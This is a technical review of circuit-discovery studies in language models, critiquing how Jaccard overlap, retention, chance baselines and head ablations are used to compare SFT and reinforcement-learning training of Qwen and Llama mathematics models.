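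A list of heads also leaves out most of what an edge method finds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which a sequence of words begins to repeat and the model must supply the next word. They used ACDC, a method that tries removing edges one at a time and discards each edge whose removal keeps the circuit's output close enough to the full model's. When they kept only the edges that appeared under all five of their prompt conditions, the models were right 12–62% of the time. When they kept all the outgoing edges of every component that had at least one of these edges, accuracy rose to 51–99%. In the largest model the difference was 85 percentage points. The same components can therefore give very different results depending on which of their connections are kept.

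The choice of prompts can change almost every edge in a circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Averaging the edge scores over all 1,000 prompts would have produced one circuit and hidden this division.

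### Jaccard overlap, retention and cross-circuit faithfulness

Let $A$ be the set of heads in the base model's circuit and $B$ the set in the trained model's. Jaccard overlap $J$ and retention $R$ both start from the number of heads in common, but divide it by different things:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad R=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Suppose the base model's circuit has 40 heads. If a trained model's circuit has 80 heads, including all 40, retention is 100% and Jaccard overlap is 50%. If another trained model's circuit has 30 heads, all from the base circuit, both figures are 75%. Retention doesn't count added heads, so a training method that doubles the size of the circuit can still score 100%. Jaccard overlap falls whether heads are added or lost, so it doesn't show which happened. Reporting both measures with the circuit sizes shows how many heads were added and how many were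 lost.

Cross-circuit faithfulness tests whether the differences between two lists of edges affect the model's behaviour. The researcher runs one task or model with only the edges found for another intact. The activations still come from the model and prompts being tested. Kisako and colleagues divide the result by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit, because even that circuit rarely reproduces the model exactly. If an SFT model had a faithfulness of 0.90 with its own edges and 0.81 with those of a GRPO model, the ratio would be 0.9, and most of the differences between the two circuits would have little effect. The test works across training methods because models trained from the same base usually have the same architecture, so every edge in one has a counterpart in the other.

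Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied the measure to two different tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. But the circuit that EAP-IG found on an equal mixture of the two sets of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

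A circuit can therefore be faithful to two tasks because it contains a mechanism for each. Similarly, if the GRPO circuit works in the SFT model, the two models may use the same mechanism, or the circuit may be broad enough to contain a different mechanism for each. The result also shows that the mix of examples shapes the circuit, so a fair comparison needs the same mix for both models.

Rai and colleagues also compared variants of a single task, such as the same question in the active and the passive voice. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. The median Jaccard overlap of the circuits' edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. An overlap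 of about 0.55 would therefore have given almost no help in predicting whether two circuits were interchangeable.

### The overlap that chance would give

Let the model have $N$ heads, with $a$ of them in the first circuit and $b$ in the second. If the second circuit were a random draw, each head in the first would have a probability of $b/N$ of also being in the second. Adding this probability over the $a$ heads gives the expected number in common, and dividing by $a$ gives the expected retention:

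$$\mathbb{E}\,|A\cap B|=\frac{ab}{N},\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{b}{N}$$

The retention expected by chance depends only on the share of the model's heads that the second circuit covers, not on the size of the first circuit.

In a model with 400 heads, randomly chosen circuits of 20 and 30 heads would share 1.5 heads on average. Expected retention would be 7.5%, and the Jaccard overlap about 0.03. The standard deviation of the number shared is about 1.1 heads, so chance would not credibly explain an overlap of ten heads.

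If both circuits had 200 heads, however, they would share 100 by chance on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Expected retention would be 50% and the Jaccard overlap about 0.33, so a finding that half of the base circuit survived training would be no better than chance. Retention of 60% would mean 120 shared heads, which is four standard deviations above chance and so very unlikely to be luck, but only a fifth of the way from chance to complete retention.

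Differences in circuit size can produce an apparent difference between training methods. Suppose the base circuit has 160 of the 400 heads, one trained model's circuit has 240, and another's has 160. Chance alone would give retentions of 60% and 40%. If the observed figures are 80% and 70%, the first method seems to preserve more. But we can measure how far each has come from chance towards complete retention:

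$$\frac{R-b/N}{1-b/N}$$

This gives 0.20/0.40 for the first model and 0.30/0.60 for the second, which are both 0.5. (If the second circuit is smaller than the first, retention can't exceed $b/a$, and this lower limit should replace the 1 in the denominator.)

A fair baseline should also allow for where the heads lie. Suppose the 400 heads are in 20 layers of 20, and two circuits have 30 heads each. The formula gives 2.25 heads in common. But if both circuits lie entirely within the first five layers, they are drawing from 100 heads instead of 400, and chance would give nine. The general version applies the formula in each layer $l$ and adds the results:

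$$\mathbb{E}\,|A\cap B|=\sum_l \frac{a_l\,b_l}{N_l}$$

Circuits do cluster in certain layers. Li and Subramani's smallest circuits kept 1% of the components, mostly from early to middle layers, except for addition in the two Gemma models. EAP-IG also drew more from early layers than relevance patching (RelP), a related method that computes its gradients differently. For such circuits, a baseline that ignores layers would underestimate the overlap expected by chance. A baseline that matches layers is strict, though, because it discounts real similarity that comes from both models doing the task at the same depth. Reporting both would show how much of the overlap comes from the circuits using the same layers.

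### How repeatable is a circuit?

Chance sets the floor for a comparison. The ceiling is lower than complete overlap, because discovery seldom returns exactly the same circuit twice.

Bayat Makou and colleagues drew their words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed condition. They ran circuit discovery three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. Circuits from the same model and condition had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Both values are far above chance, since random sets with the same number of edges would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01, respectively. Still, in the largest model, a fresh set of prompts changed about 44% of a circuit's edges. Changing the frequency band as well lowered the overlap by no more than 0.032.

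The circuits still worked almost equally well. On average, a circuit from one run kept 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on the prompts of another run in the same condition. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core. In the four larger models, this core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal edges and the full circuit. Of the edges specific to one frequency band, 87–93% appeared in only one of the three runs. Band-specific edges also improved accuracy on the other bands nearly as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method finds one of many subgraphs that do the same job, so different edge lists aren't enough to show different mechanisms.

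Their tests can detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that the circuits differed in both function and structure. However, the main result comes from a simple copying task and from ACDC rather than EAP-IG. EAP-IG circuits of the same size did badly on that task. In the four larger models, they gave the right word 2–15% of the time, compared with 88–96% for ACDC circuits, and the two methods' edge sets overlapped by only 0.28–0.42.

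Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of EAP-IG itself by repeating circuit discovery on 100 resampled sets of prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They report that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every source of variation they tried, including the prompt sample, the wording and the method's settings. EAP-IG's use of an approximation explains only part of this instability. When they computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, those effects also varied widely between prompts of the same kind.

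Such noise can make heads seem to emerge. Suppose 20 heads score so close to the cut-off that each gets into the circuit half the time. Two independent runs on the same unchanged model would disagree about ten of them on average, with five appearing to be new and five appearing to be lost.

Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to EAP-IG's shortcut of multiplying the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and then stays constant while the gradient is 0, the true effect is 2, but the EAP-IG estimate is 1. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits found with CEAP on different samples agreed with one another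 at least as well as those found with EAP-IG. The circuits found with CEAP still differ between sentence templates, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model using different circuits for them.

### Are circuits specific to a task?

A head that stays in a circuit after training may be part of the mechanism for that task, or the model may need it for almost any task. Li and Subramani measured how much circuits for different tasks overlap, using addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. At the level of heads and whole MLPs, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method changed the components in the circuit more than changing the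 task did.

The two Gemma 2 models had the highest overlaps, from 0.62 to 1.00. Much of this is because their circuits were mostly MLPs, 93.5% in one model and 98.5% in the other. At the 10% cut-off, a circuit for a single prompt has 24 components. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 MLPs, they share at least 22, so their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks. Drawing 24 components at random from all 234, regardless of type, would give an overlap of about 0.05. The Gemma figures are therefore poor evidence that different tasks use the same attention heads.

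Ablation gives better evidence that the circuits are not specific to their tasks. Across the five models, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads, L4H10, sends 76% of its attention from the final position to the start-of-text marker. Another, L15H18, attends to the digits in addition and to the names in indirect object identification, so someone who studied only arithmetic would take it for an arithmetic head.

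Li and Subramani got nearly the opposite result when they divided the MLPs into neurons, the individual units inside them. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. The neuron circuits for two tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two parts of ARC, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. But the neuron circuits varied greatly between prompts. For a typical model and task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and whole MLPs.

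Edges seem to be more task-specific than heads. Kisako and colleagues ran EAP-IG on five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters and found similar edge circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words, but largely separate ones for arithmetic and grammar. The poor transfer between addition and entity binding in Rai and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Tasks may use many of the same heads but connect them differently. If so, comparing heads alone would overstate how much two circuits have in common.

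### Controls for comparing training methods

A comparison of SFT and RL needs to repeat circuit discovery on each model, with a fresh sample of prompts each time. Wu and colleagues use a procedure that is easy to copy. They draw four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, find a circuit for each, and compare all six pairs. An overlap of 0.40 between the base and trained models is hardly evidence of change if two runs on the base model overlap by 0.45, but it is strong evidence if they overlap by 0.90. Keeping only the edges that most runs select also removes some noise, and it raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits by about five percentage points.

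Researchers also need to repeat the training with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and, in RL, the answers that the model samples. With only one run of each method, researchers can't tell an effect of the method from an effect of the seed. The stability studies described above mostly examined released models, so they don't show how much a circuit varies when the same post-training is repeated with a new seed. Three runs of each method would give three pairs of SFT models, three pairs of RL models and nine mixed pairs. If circuits overlap as much in the mixed pairs as in the others, the choice of method has made no detectable difference.

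Random sets of components provide a baseline for both overlap and ablation. They should match the circuit in size, type of component and, ideally, layer. Li and Subramani's controls match size and type but not layer. In OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components, they found that late in pretraining, removing a random 10% of components harmed performance on the colour task as much as removing a circuit of the same size. A drop in accuracy after ablating emergent heads therefore means little unless the researcher also ablates the same number of other heads from the same layers for comparison.

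Repeating the measurements on an unrelated task would show whether the retained heads are specific to the task under study. If a model trained on mathematics keeps 80% of its base circuit for mathematics and also 80% of its base circuit for subject–verb agreement, the overlap for mathematics may reflect general-purpose components that training did not change.

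## Which attention heads appear when one maths model is trained by each method?

Park and colleagues trained one small mathematics model by SFT and by GRPO on the same problems, and extracted a circuit every 100 training steps. They conclude that SFT adds many attention heads to the circuit and keeps them, while GRPO adds a few at a time and later drops most of them. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and Park still listed it as under review in April 2026.

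### The training runs

The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is an open 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, specialised for mathematics. It has 336 attention heads, 12 in each of its 28 layers. Park and colleagues trained it by SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They ran GRPO on the same collection, at two learning rates, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They also examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by distillation. The SFT run was also close to distillation, because its examples were reasoning traces chosen to have a similar effect.

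| Setting | SFT | GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k (main run) | GRPO on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Answers sampled per question | none | 16 | 16 |

The learning rate, which scales how far the weights move at each update, was 40 times as high for SFT as for the main GRPO run on the same problems.

It is also unclear which model GRPO started from. An appendix lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had extra training in following instructions, but the tables and figures name the plain version. If GRPO started from the Instruct version and the base circuit came from the plain one, the instruction training could account for some of the heads credited to GRPO.

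Park and colleagues scored the edges with EAP-IG, using the KL divergence and 100 integration steps, and kept the top 5,000. The model has about 184,000 edges if they are counted the way Hanna and colleagues count GPT-2 small's, so each circuit starts with 2.7% of them. Park and colleagues then used a threshold of 0.1 to remove the less important edges and heads.

This threshold appears to apply to the raw scores. If so, the number of heads depends on the overall size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a head's highest-scoring edge scores 0.06 in the base model. If training doubles every score in the network, that edge scores 0.12 and the head counts as emergent, although its rank has not changed. Training could raise the scores this way by strengthening connections throughout the network. A change of prompts could also raise them, since the scores estimate how far the output moves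 between the clean and the corrupted prompt.

### How many heads emerged?

The prompts for the main counts came from AIME'24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students.

| Model | Attention heads |
|---|---|
| Base model | 56 in the circuit |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 emergent |
| Distilled by DeepSeek | 32 emergent |
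| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 emergent |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 emergent |

After distillation, the circuit still included all of the base circuit's MLPs and about two-thirds of its heads (about 37 of 56). Adding the 32 emergent heads gives a circuit of about 69 heads, or 21% of the model's total. A random set of that size would include about 21% of the base circuit's heads, so distillation preserved much more of the base circuit than chance would. But about a third of the base circuit's heads dropped out, so Park and colleagues are only partly right that distillation extends the existing machinery without replacing it.

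The emergent heads also differed in depth. Distillation added them mostly in early and middle layers, SFT mostly in middle and late layers, and GRPO across the network. A few early heads, such as L5H1, emerged under SFT and under GRPO on both sets of problems. Distillation and SFT used the same kind of loss on similar material and still added heads at different depths, which complicates any attempt to infer the training method from where heads appear.

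The GRPO counts probably pool heads from several checkpoints rather than showing a single circuit. Park and colleagues mention only one emergent head when they describe an experiment with GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k at step 2,500, so the 19 heads in the table can't all have been in the circuit at that point.

Pooling matters because a head that passes the threshold once, even by luck, stays on the list. Suppose 20 heads score a little below the threshold, and noise gives each a 10% chance of passing it at any checkpoint. A typical checkpoint would have two emergent heads. Over 25 checkpoints, though, about 19 of the 20 would pass at least once and enter the pooled count, even if GRPO had changed nothing.

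### Heads that stay and heads that come and go

About half of the heads that emerged under SFT had appeared by step 100, and most of the emergent heads remained until the final checkpoint. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they built the circuits from AMC problems, which come from an easier contest. They take this as a sign that SFT steadily builds new pathways for reasoning.

Under GRPO, the number of newly active heads rose and fell throughout training, and its curve resembled that of the accuracy reward. Heads that emerged early often disappeared later. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO activates heads, keeps those that raise the reward and prunes the rest.

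This interpretation goes well beyond what the curves show. As the formula for the advantage shows, GRPO scores whole answers; it never evaluates individual heads or switches them off. Every head keeps writing to the residual stream throughout training. A head "emerges" when one of its edges passes the threshold and is "pruned" when that edge falls back below it. The two curves could also have a common cause. If the model's answers followed the required format more reliably for a while, the reward would rise, and the scores of heads that respond to the format might change too.

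Noise could cause some of the changes in which heads appear. EAP-IG circuits vary even when the model stays the same, so heads close to the threshold would pass it at some checkpoints and miss it at others. Repeating the discovery several times at one checkpoint would show how much of the fluctuation is noise. But noise doesn't explain the SFT pattern well, because heads that passed the threshold by luck wouldn't stay above it for the rest of the run. The persistence of the SFT heads is the firmest result in the study, although it may reflect style more than reasoning.

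Park and colleagues also compare the models without a threshold. Let $I_{\text{pre}}$ be the importance of a head in the base model, as estimated from its EAP-IG scores, and $I_{\text{post}}$ its importance after training. They calculate

$$E=\frac{I_{\text{post}}-I_{\text{pre}}}{I_{\text{post}}+I_{\text{pre}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is close to 1 for a head that mattered only after training, 0 for one that mattered equally in both models, and close to −1 for one that mattered only before. Judging by eye, they find that the heads with the largest changes match those that appear most often in the circuits.

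The check makes it less likely that the threshold created the whole pattern. But any distortion in the scores or the prompts also affects the check, and the ratio doesn't show how important a head is. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 and a rise from 1 to 3 both give $E = 0.5$.

### The repeat in Llama

Park and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. SFT again added many heads, which accumulated over the checkpoints, but this time they were in the early and middle layers. This may be because Llama starts out weaker at arithmetic, as Park and colleagues suggest, or because Llama and Qwen differ in architecture and earlier training. Two models are too few to separate these explanations.

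GRPO looked more like SFT in Llama than it had in Qwen, although the number of newly active heads still fluctuated with the reward. This is the paper's only test of both methods in a second model family, so it is evidence against the idea that GRPO generally activates a small and short-lived set of heads.

### What happened when the heads were switched off?

If the emergent heads perform the reasoning learned in training, removing them should lower scores on reasoning problems more than removing other heads does. To test this, Park and colleagues set the output of about five to ten heads to zero and ran the models on several benchmarks. They compared emergent heads with heads from the base model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For the distilled models, they used base-model heads found only in the base circuit. The table gives the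 percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | No heads removed | Emergent heads removed | Base-model heads removed | TriviaQA heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME'24 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 1.5B, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 7B, AIME'24 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Distilled 7B, AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Base 1.5B, AIME'24 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 0.05 |
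| Base 1.5B, AMC | 38.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 3.4 |

In the distilled 1.5B model, removing emergent heads lowered the score on both contests, including a drop from 26.6 to 16.6 on AIME'25. This is the table's best evidence that these heads matter to reasoning. But removing the base-model heads did more damage on AMC, where the score fell by 13.2 points instead of 7.2, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it fell from 18.6 to 12.1 instead of 17.1. The distilled model evidently still depended on these base-model heads, although they had dropped out during distillation according to the circuit comparison, so a head can leave the circuit and still contribute.

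The results for the 7B model are harder to reconcile with the paper's account. The AIME'24 score rose from 40.0 to 53.3 when the emergent heads were removed, but it also rose to 53.3 without the base-model heads and to 50.0 without the TriviaQA heads. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads are unimportant for reasoning or even confuse the model. Some heads may well do this, and *Causal Head Gating*, which classifies heads by their effect on a task, has a separate category for interfering heads alongside facilitating and irrelevant ones. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if all three groups interfered with the same contest to almost the same degree. A simpler explanation is that the run with no heads removed scored low by chance.

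AIME'24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 means the model solved 16 problems instead of 12. The paper describes averaging over several answers per problem, but all of the distilled models' AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, as if each model had answered each problem once. For scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 13 points, so the apparent improvement is about one standard error. In the distilled 1.5B model, the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem.

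The base 7B model shows similar instability. With all its heads intact, it solved 32.5% of the AMC problems, fewer than the 1.5B model. Every ablation raised this score, to between 37.3% and 43.3%.

### Were the emergent heads already important?

Another set of interventions used heads that emerged under SFT and GRPO. The GRPO heads came from the circuit after 100 steps of training on GSM8K. MATH is also a collection of competition problems, which are easier on average than those in AIME.

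| Intervention | AIME'24 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads set to zero | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SFT heads multiplied by 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads multiplied by 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| GRPO heads multiplied by 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

Setting the SFT heads to zero reduced the model's scores to nearly zero, but what this shows depends on which model the heads were removed from. Park and colleagues describe removing emergent heads from the trained model and rescaling them in the base model. However, the results table lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the model for every row, and its scores without intervention, 13.3 on AIME'24 and 38.5 on AMC, are identical to the base model's in the earlier ablations. The rescaling was therefore done in the base model, and the near-zero scores probably come from there too. Some doubt remains because the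 text reports a similar collapse across checkpoints.

If the base model was the one ablated, the "emergent" heads were indispensable before SFT began. They would then be missing from the base circuit only because their edges scored too low on the base model's prompts. SFT may have made them more important or changed what they do, but it did not bring them into use. If an SFT checkpoint was ablated instead, interpreting the result requires that checkpoint's score with all its heads intact, which the table does not give. The base model's score of 13.3 cannot be used in its place, because Park and colleagues report that SFT caused more new errors than it corrected.

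In the earlier ablations of the base 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowered the AIME'24 score to 9.0 and the AMC score to 35.6. Removing heads from the base circuit lowered them to 8.3 and 34.2. This is some evidence that the emergent heads, which are outside the base circuit, mattered almost as much to the base model as the heads inside it.

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2026) also reports evidence that fine-tuning changes attention behaviour little or not at all. The paper measures which heads are inactive, which is coarser than measuring what a head contributes to a maths problem. Still, the finding fits better with training that adjusts active heads than with training that activates inactive ones.

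A model that had lost only its more advanced reasoning should still solve some of the easier problems in MATH, but this one scored 0.1%. More likely, it could no longer write usable answers. Removing TriviaQA heads from the distilled 1.5B model also reduced every score to zero, so a total collapse is not specific to heads found with mathematics problems. The paper reports no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the SFT heads are special or whether this small model breaks when it loses almost any ten heads at that depth.

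Park and colleagues defend zero ablation as a practical substitute for more complicated patching experiments, and they tried mean ablation in a pilot. But the benchmark scores in their tables come from setting heads to zero or rescaling them, so a collapse in a score may reflect only the loss of a head's constant output.

Rescaling, a gentler test, gave mixed results. Halving the strength of the GRPO heads lowered the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised AMC to 42.1 and MATH to 63.0. Park and colleagues conclude that the heads are specialised for AIME-style problems and interfere on other tests. Yet strengthening the same heads by 30% also lowered AIME'24 to 3.3 and raised MATH, to 60.2. If the heads helped on AIME and interfered on MATH, weakening and strengthening them should have had opposite effects on each score, at least for small changes. Only AMC showed this pattern, falling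 to 30.1 when the heads were strengthened.

The base model may happen to have the best setting for AIME, so that any change makes it worse, but chance is an equally plausible explanation. The fall from 13.3 to 3.3 means the model solved one problem instead of four. If the two scores came from independent runs with one answer per problem, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The MATH results deserve more weight because they cover more problems, but they improved under both changes, so we can learn little from them about what the heads do.

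Park and colleagues also strengthened the one emergent head from step 2,500 of GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k. The AMC score fell slightly, the MATH score rose slightly and the AIME'24 score barely moved. Such small effects are expected from changing one head out of 336 by 30%, and they give little support to the description of GRPO's changes as minimal but high-impact.

### The prompts changed along with the model

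Park and colleagues used an opening in each model's own style as its clean prompt, so EAP-IG scored edges by their effect on how the model continues that opening. This is quite different from finding the edges that the model uses to solve the problem, particularly since the base model fails 26 of the 30 AIME problems.

The paper's sample answers show how much the styles diverged. One problem asks for the largest possible real part of an expression involving a complex number of magnitude 4. The base model correctly answered 540. After 1,000 steps of SFT, the model began in the chatty style of its training examples and also reached 540, but then checked its work and ended with 286. After 2,500 steps of GRPO, the model set out numbered steps much as the base model had. It made a sign error that should have led to about 599, but it answered 1,134.

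SFT had therefore changed how the model opens an answer, while GRPO had left the opening closer to the base model's. If the prompts followed each model's style, the SFT prompts would have differed more from the base prompts than the GRPO prompts would. Heads that respond to the new style would then emerge under SFT and remain for as long as the model kept writing that way. This could explain both main findings about SFT, that many heads emerged and that they appeared early and lasted. The difference between the trained models would be real, but it would be in how they write as much as in how they reason.

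Park and colleagues also found two cases in which changing the prompt altered a circuit without any training. They built a second circuit for the distilled 7B model from an answer that lacked the usual marker opening its reasoning, and this circuit was more complex than the original. They also studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. Its circuit contained many more attention heads with reasoning switched off than with it on, although the weights were the same in both modes.

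Qwen3-8B used extra heads with reasoning off, when it solved only 30.0% of the AIME'24 problems, compared with 80.0% with reasoning on, so the extra heads were not a sign of better reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to compensate. When they removed some of these heads with reasoning off, the AIME'24 score rose to 36.6, but the AMC score fell from 67.4 to 61.4. The intact model also did slightly better on AIME'24 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem. Because the number of heads can differ without any difference in training, the gap between 34 heads and 19 does not by itself show what SFT and GRPO did to the weights. Running the base, SFT and GRPO models on the same prompts would remove most of this uncertainty.

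### The learning rates

The 40-fold difference in learning rate may also explain why there were fewer GRPO heads, since a run that changes the weights less will probably push fewer heads past a fixed threshold, whichever algorithm it uses. The GSM8K run is slight evidence against this, because its learning rate was five times that of the main run on OpenR1-Math-220k and it produced almost the same number of emergent heads, 20 instead of 19. But it also used different problems and made only one pass through them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

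For their second GRPO run on OpenR1-Math-220k, Park and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, 20 times the rate in their main run and half the rate for SFT. They report that the number of newly active heads again rose and fell with the reward, so the very low rate in the main run is less likely to be the only cause of the fluctuation. The second run doesn't show how many heads each method adds for a given amount of change in the weights, because runs with similar learning rates can still change the weights by very different amounts.

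## Does reinforcement learning keep more of the original circuit?

When Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared RL with SFT, they counted both the heads that emerged in a circuit and the heads that training removed from it. Zhang and colleagues studied how adding RL changes the strength of a model's connections.

### Science questions in a 3-billion-parameter model

Catastrophic forgetting is the damage that training on a new task does to a model's earlier abilities. RL seems to cause less of it than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* reports this for Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports it for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that RL causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the model's existing circuits.

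Their base model was also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads, 16 in each of its 36 layers. They trained it on SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. For RL, they used Dr.GRPO with 64 answers per question, rewarded only correct answers, and applied no KL penalty. They then used differential binary masking (DBM) to find a circuit for chemistry questions in the base, SFT and RL models.

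The base circuit has 297 heads, just over half of the model's total. The SFT circuit has about 265 heads and includes about 52% of the base circuit's heads. The RL circuit has about 296 heads and includes about 68% of the base circuit's heads.

We can calculate from these figures that SFT removed about 143 heads from the circuit and added about 111, while RL removed about 95 and added about 94. RL therefore replaced nearly a third of the circuit's heads while barely changing its size. It kept more of the base circuit than SFT did, but it removed and added far more heads than it should have if it only sharpened what was already there.

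These circuits are for the task the models were trained on, whereas forgetting concerns other tasks. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested for forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming, but they did not look for circuits for these tasks. The heads that RL preserved may matter to them too, since circuits for different tasks share many heads. To show that preserving these heads prevents forgetting, researchers would have to find a circuit for a task such as programming before and after each kind of training, and check whether models that lose more of the circuit also forget more.

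### How much of the overlap is chance?

Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, but their circuit sizes are enough to calculate one. The retention expected by chance is 265/576 for SFT and 296/576 for RL.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Retention reported | 52% | 68% |
| Retention expected by chance | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Margin over chance | 6 points | 17 points |
| Highest retention possible at this circuit size | 89.2% | 99.7% |
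| Distance covered from chance to the highest possible | 14% | 34% |

Only the first row comes from the paper, and the other rows are calculated. The RL circuit's larger size accounts for about 5 of the 16 points between SFT and RL, which leaves a sizeable difference of 11 points. The number of shared heads expected by chance has a standard deviation of about six, so the number the SFT circuit shares is about three standard deviations above chance, and the number the RL circuit shares is about eight above.

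If both circuits favour the same layers, more heads would be retained by chance. For example, if each circuit contained 70% of the heads in the same half of the layers and 30% of the heads in the other half, expected retention would be 58%, above SFT's 52%. A baseline matched by layer could therefore remove SFT's small margin over chance, but RL's retention would probably still exceed the baseline.

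The paper also reports retention after each of the two epochs (passes through the training data) that produced its highest-scoring models. SFT kept 63.5% of the base circuit after the first epoch and 59.0% after the second, while RL kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. The paper doesn't explain why these final figures differ from the 52% and 68% it gives elsewhere. If the circuits were the same size in both sets of figures, SFT would be 13 points above chance and RL 21, so RL would still be ahead, but by 8 points instead of 11.

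The results give little support to Rojas Nunez and colleagues' suggestion that RL restored parts of the circuit during the second epoch. The rise from 69.8% to 72.5% amounts to only eight heads, and DBM could easily select eight different heads if it ran twice on the same model. Over the same epoch, the paper's measure of how strongly the circuit controls the choice of answer fell from 15.8 to 10.6 under RL and from 10.4 to 6.3 under SFT.

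Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report running DBM more than once on the unchanged base model, so some of the apparent loss of heads under either method may be noise. They also don't report training with different seeds, and they acknowledge that one model is too few to generalise from.

It's also unclear how thoroughly other researchers have reviewed the work. The paper has the proceedings footer of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but the conference's listing doesn't show whether it was in the main programme or a workshop.

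### Where did the RL run start?

The methods section describes training the base model with SFT, then training the resulting model with Dr.GRPO. But the figure that tracks retention during training shows both methods starting with the complete base circuit, as if each had started from the base model. The conclusion depends on which account is correct.

SFT removed 143 heads from the circuit, and RL removed 95. If both runs started from the base model, these counts are directly comparable and support the claim that RL preserves more of the circuit.

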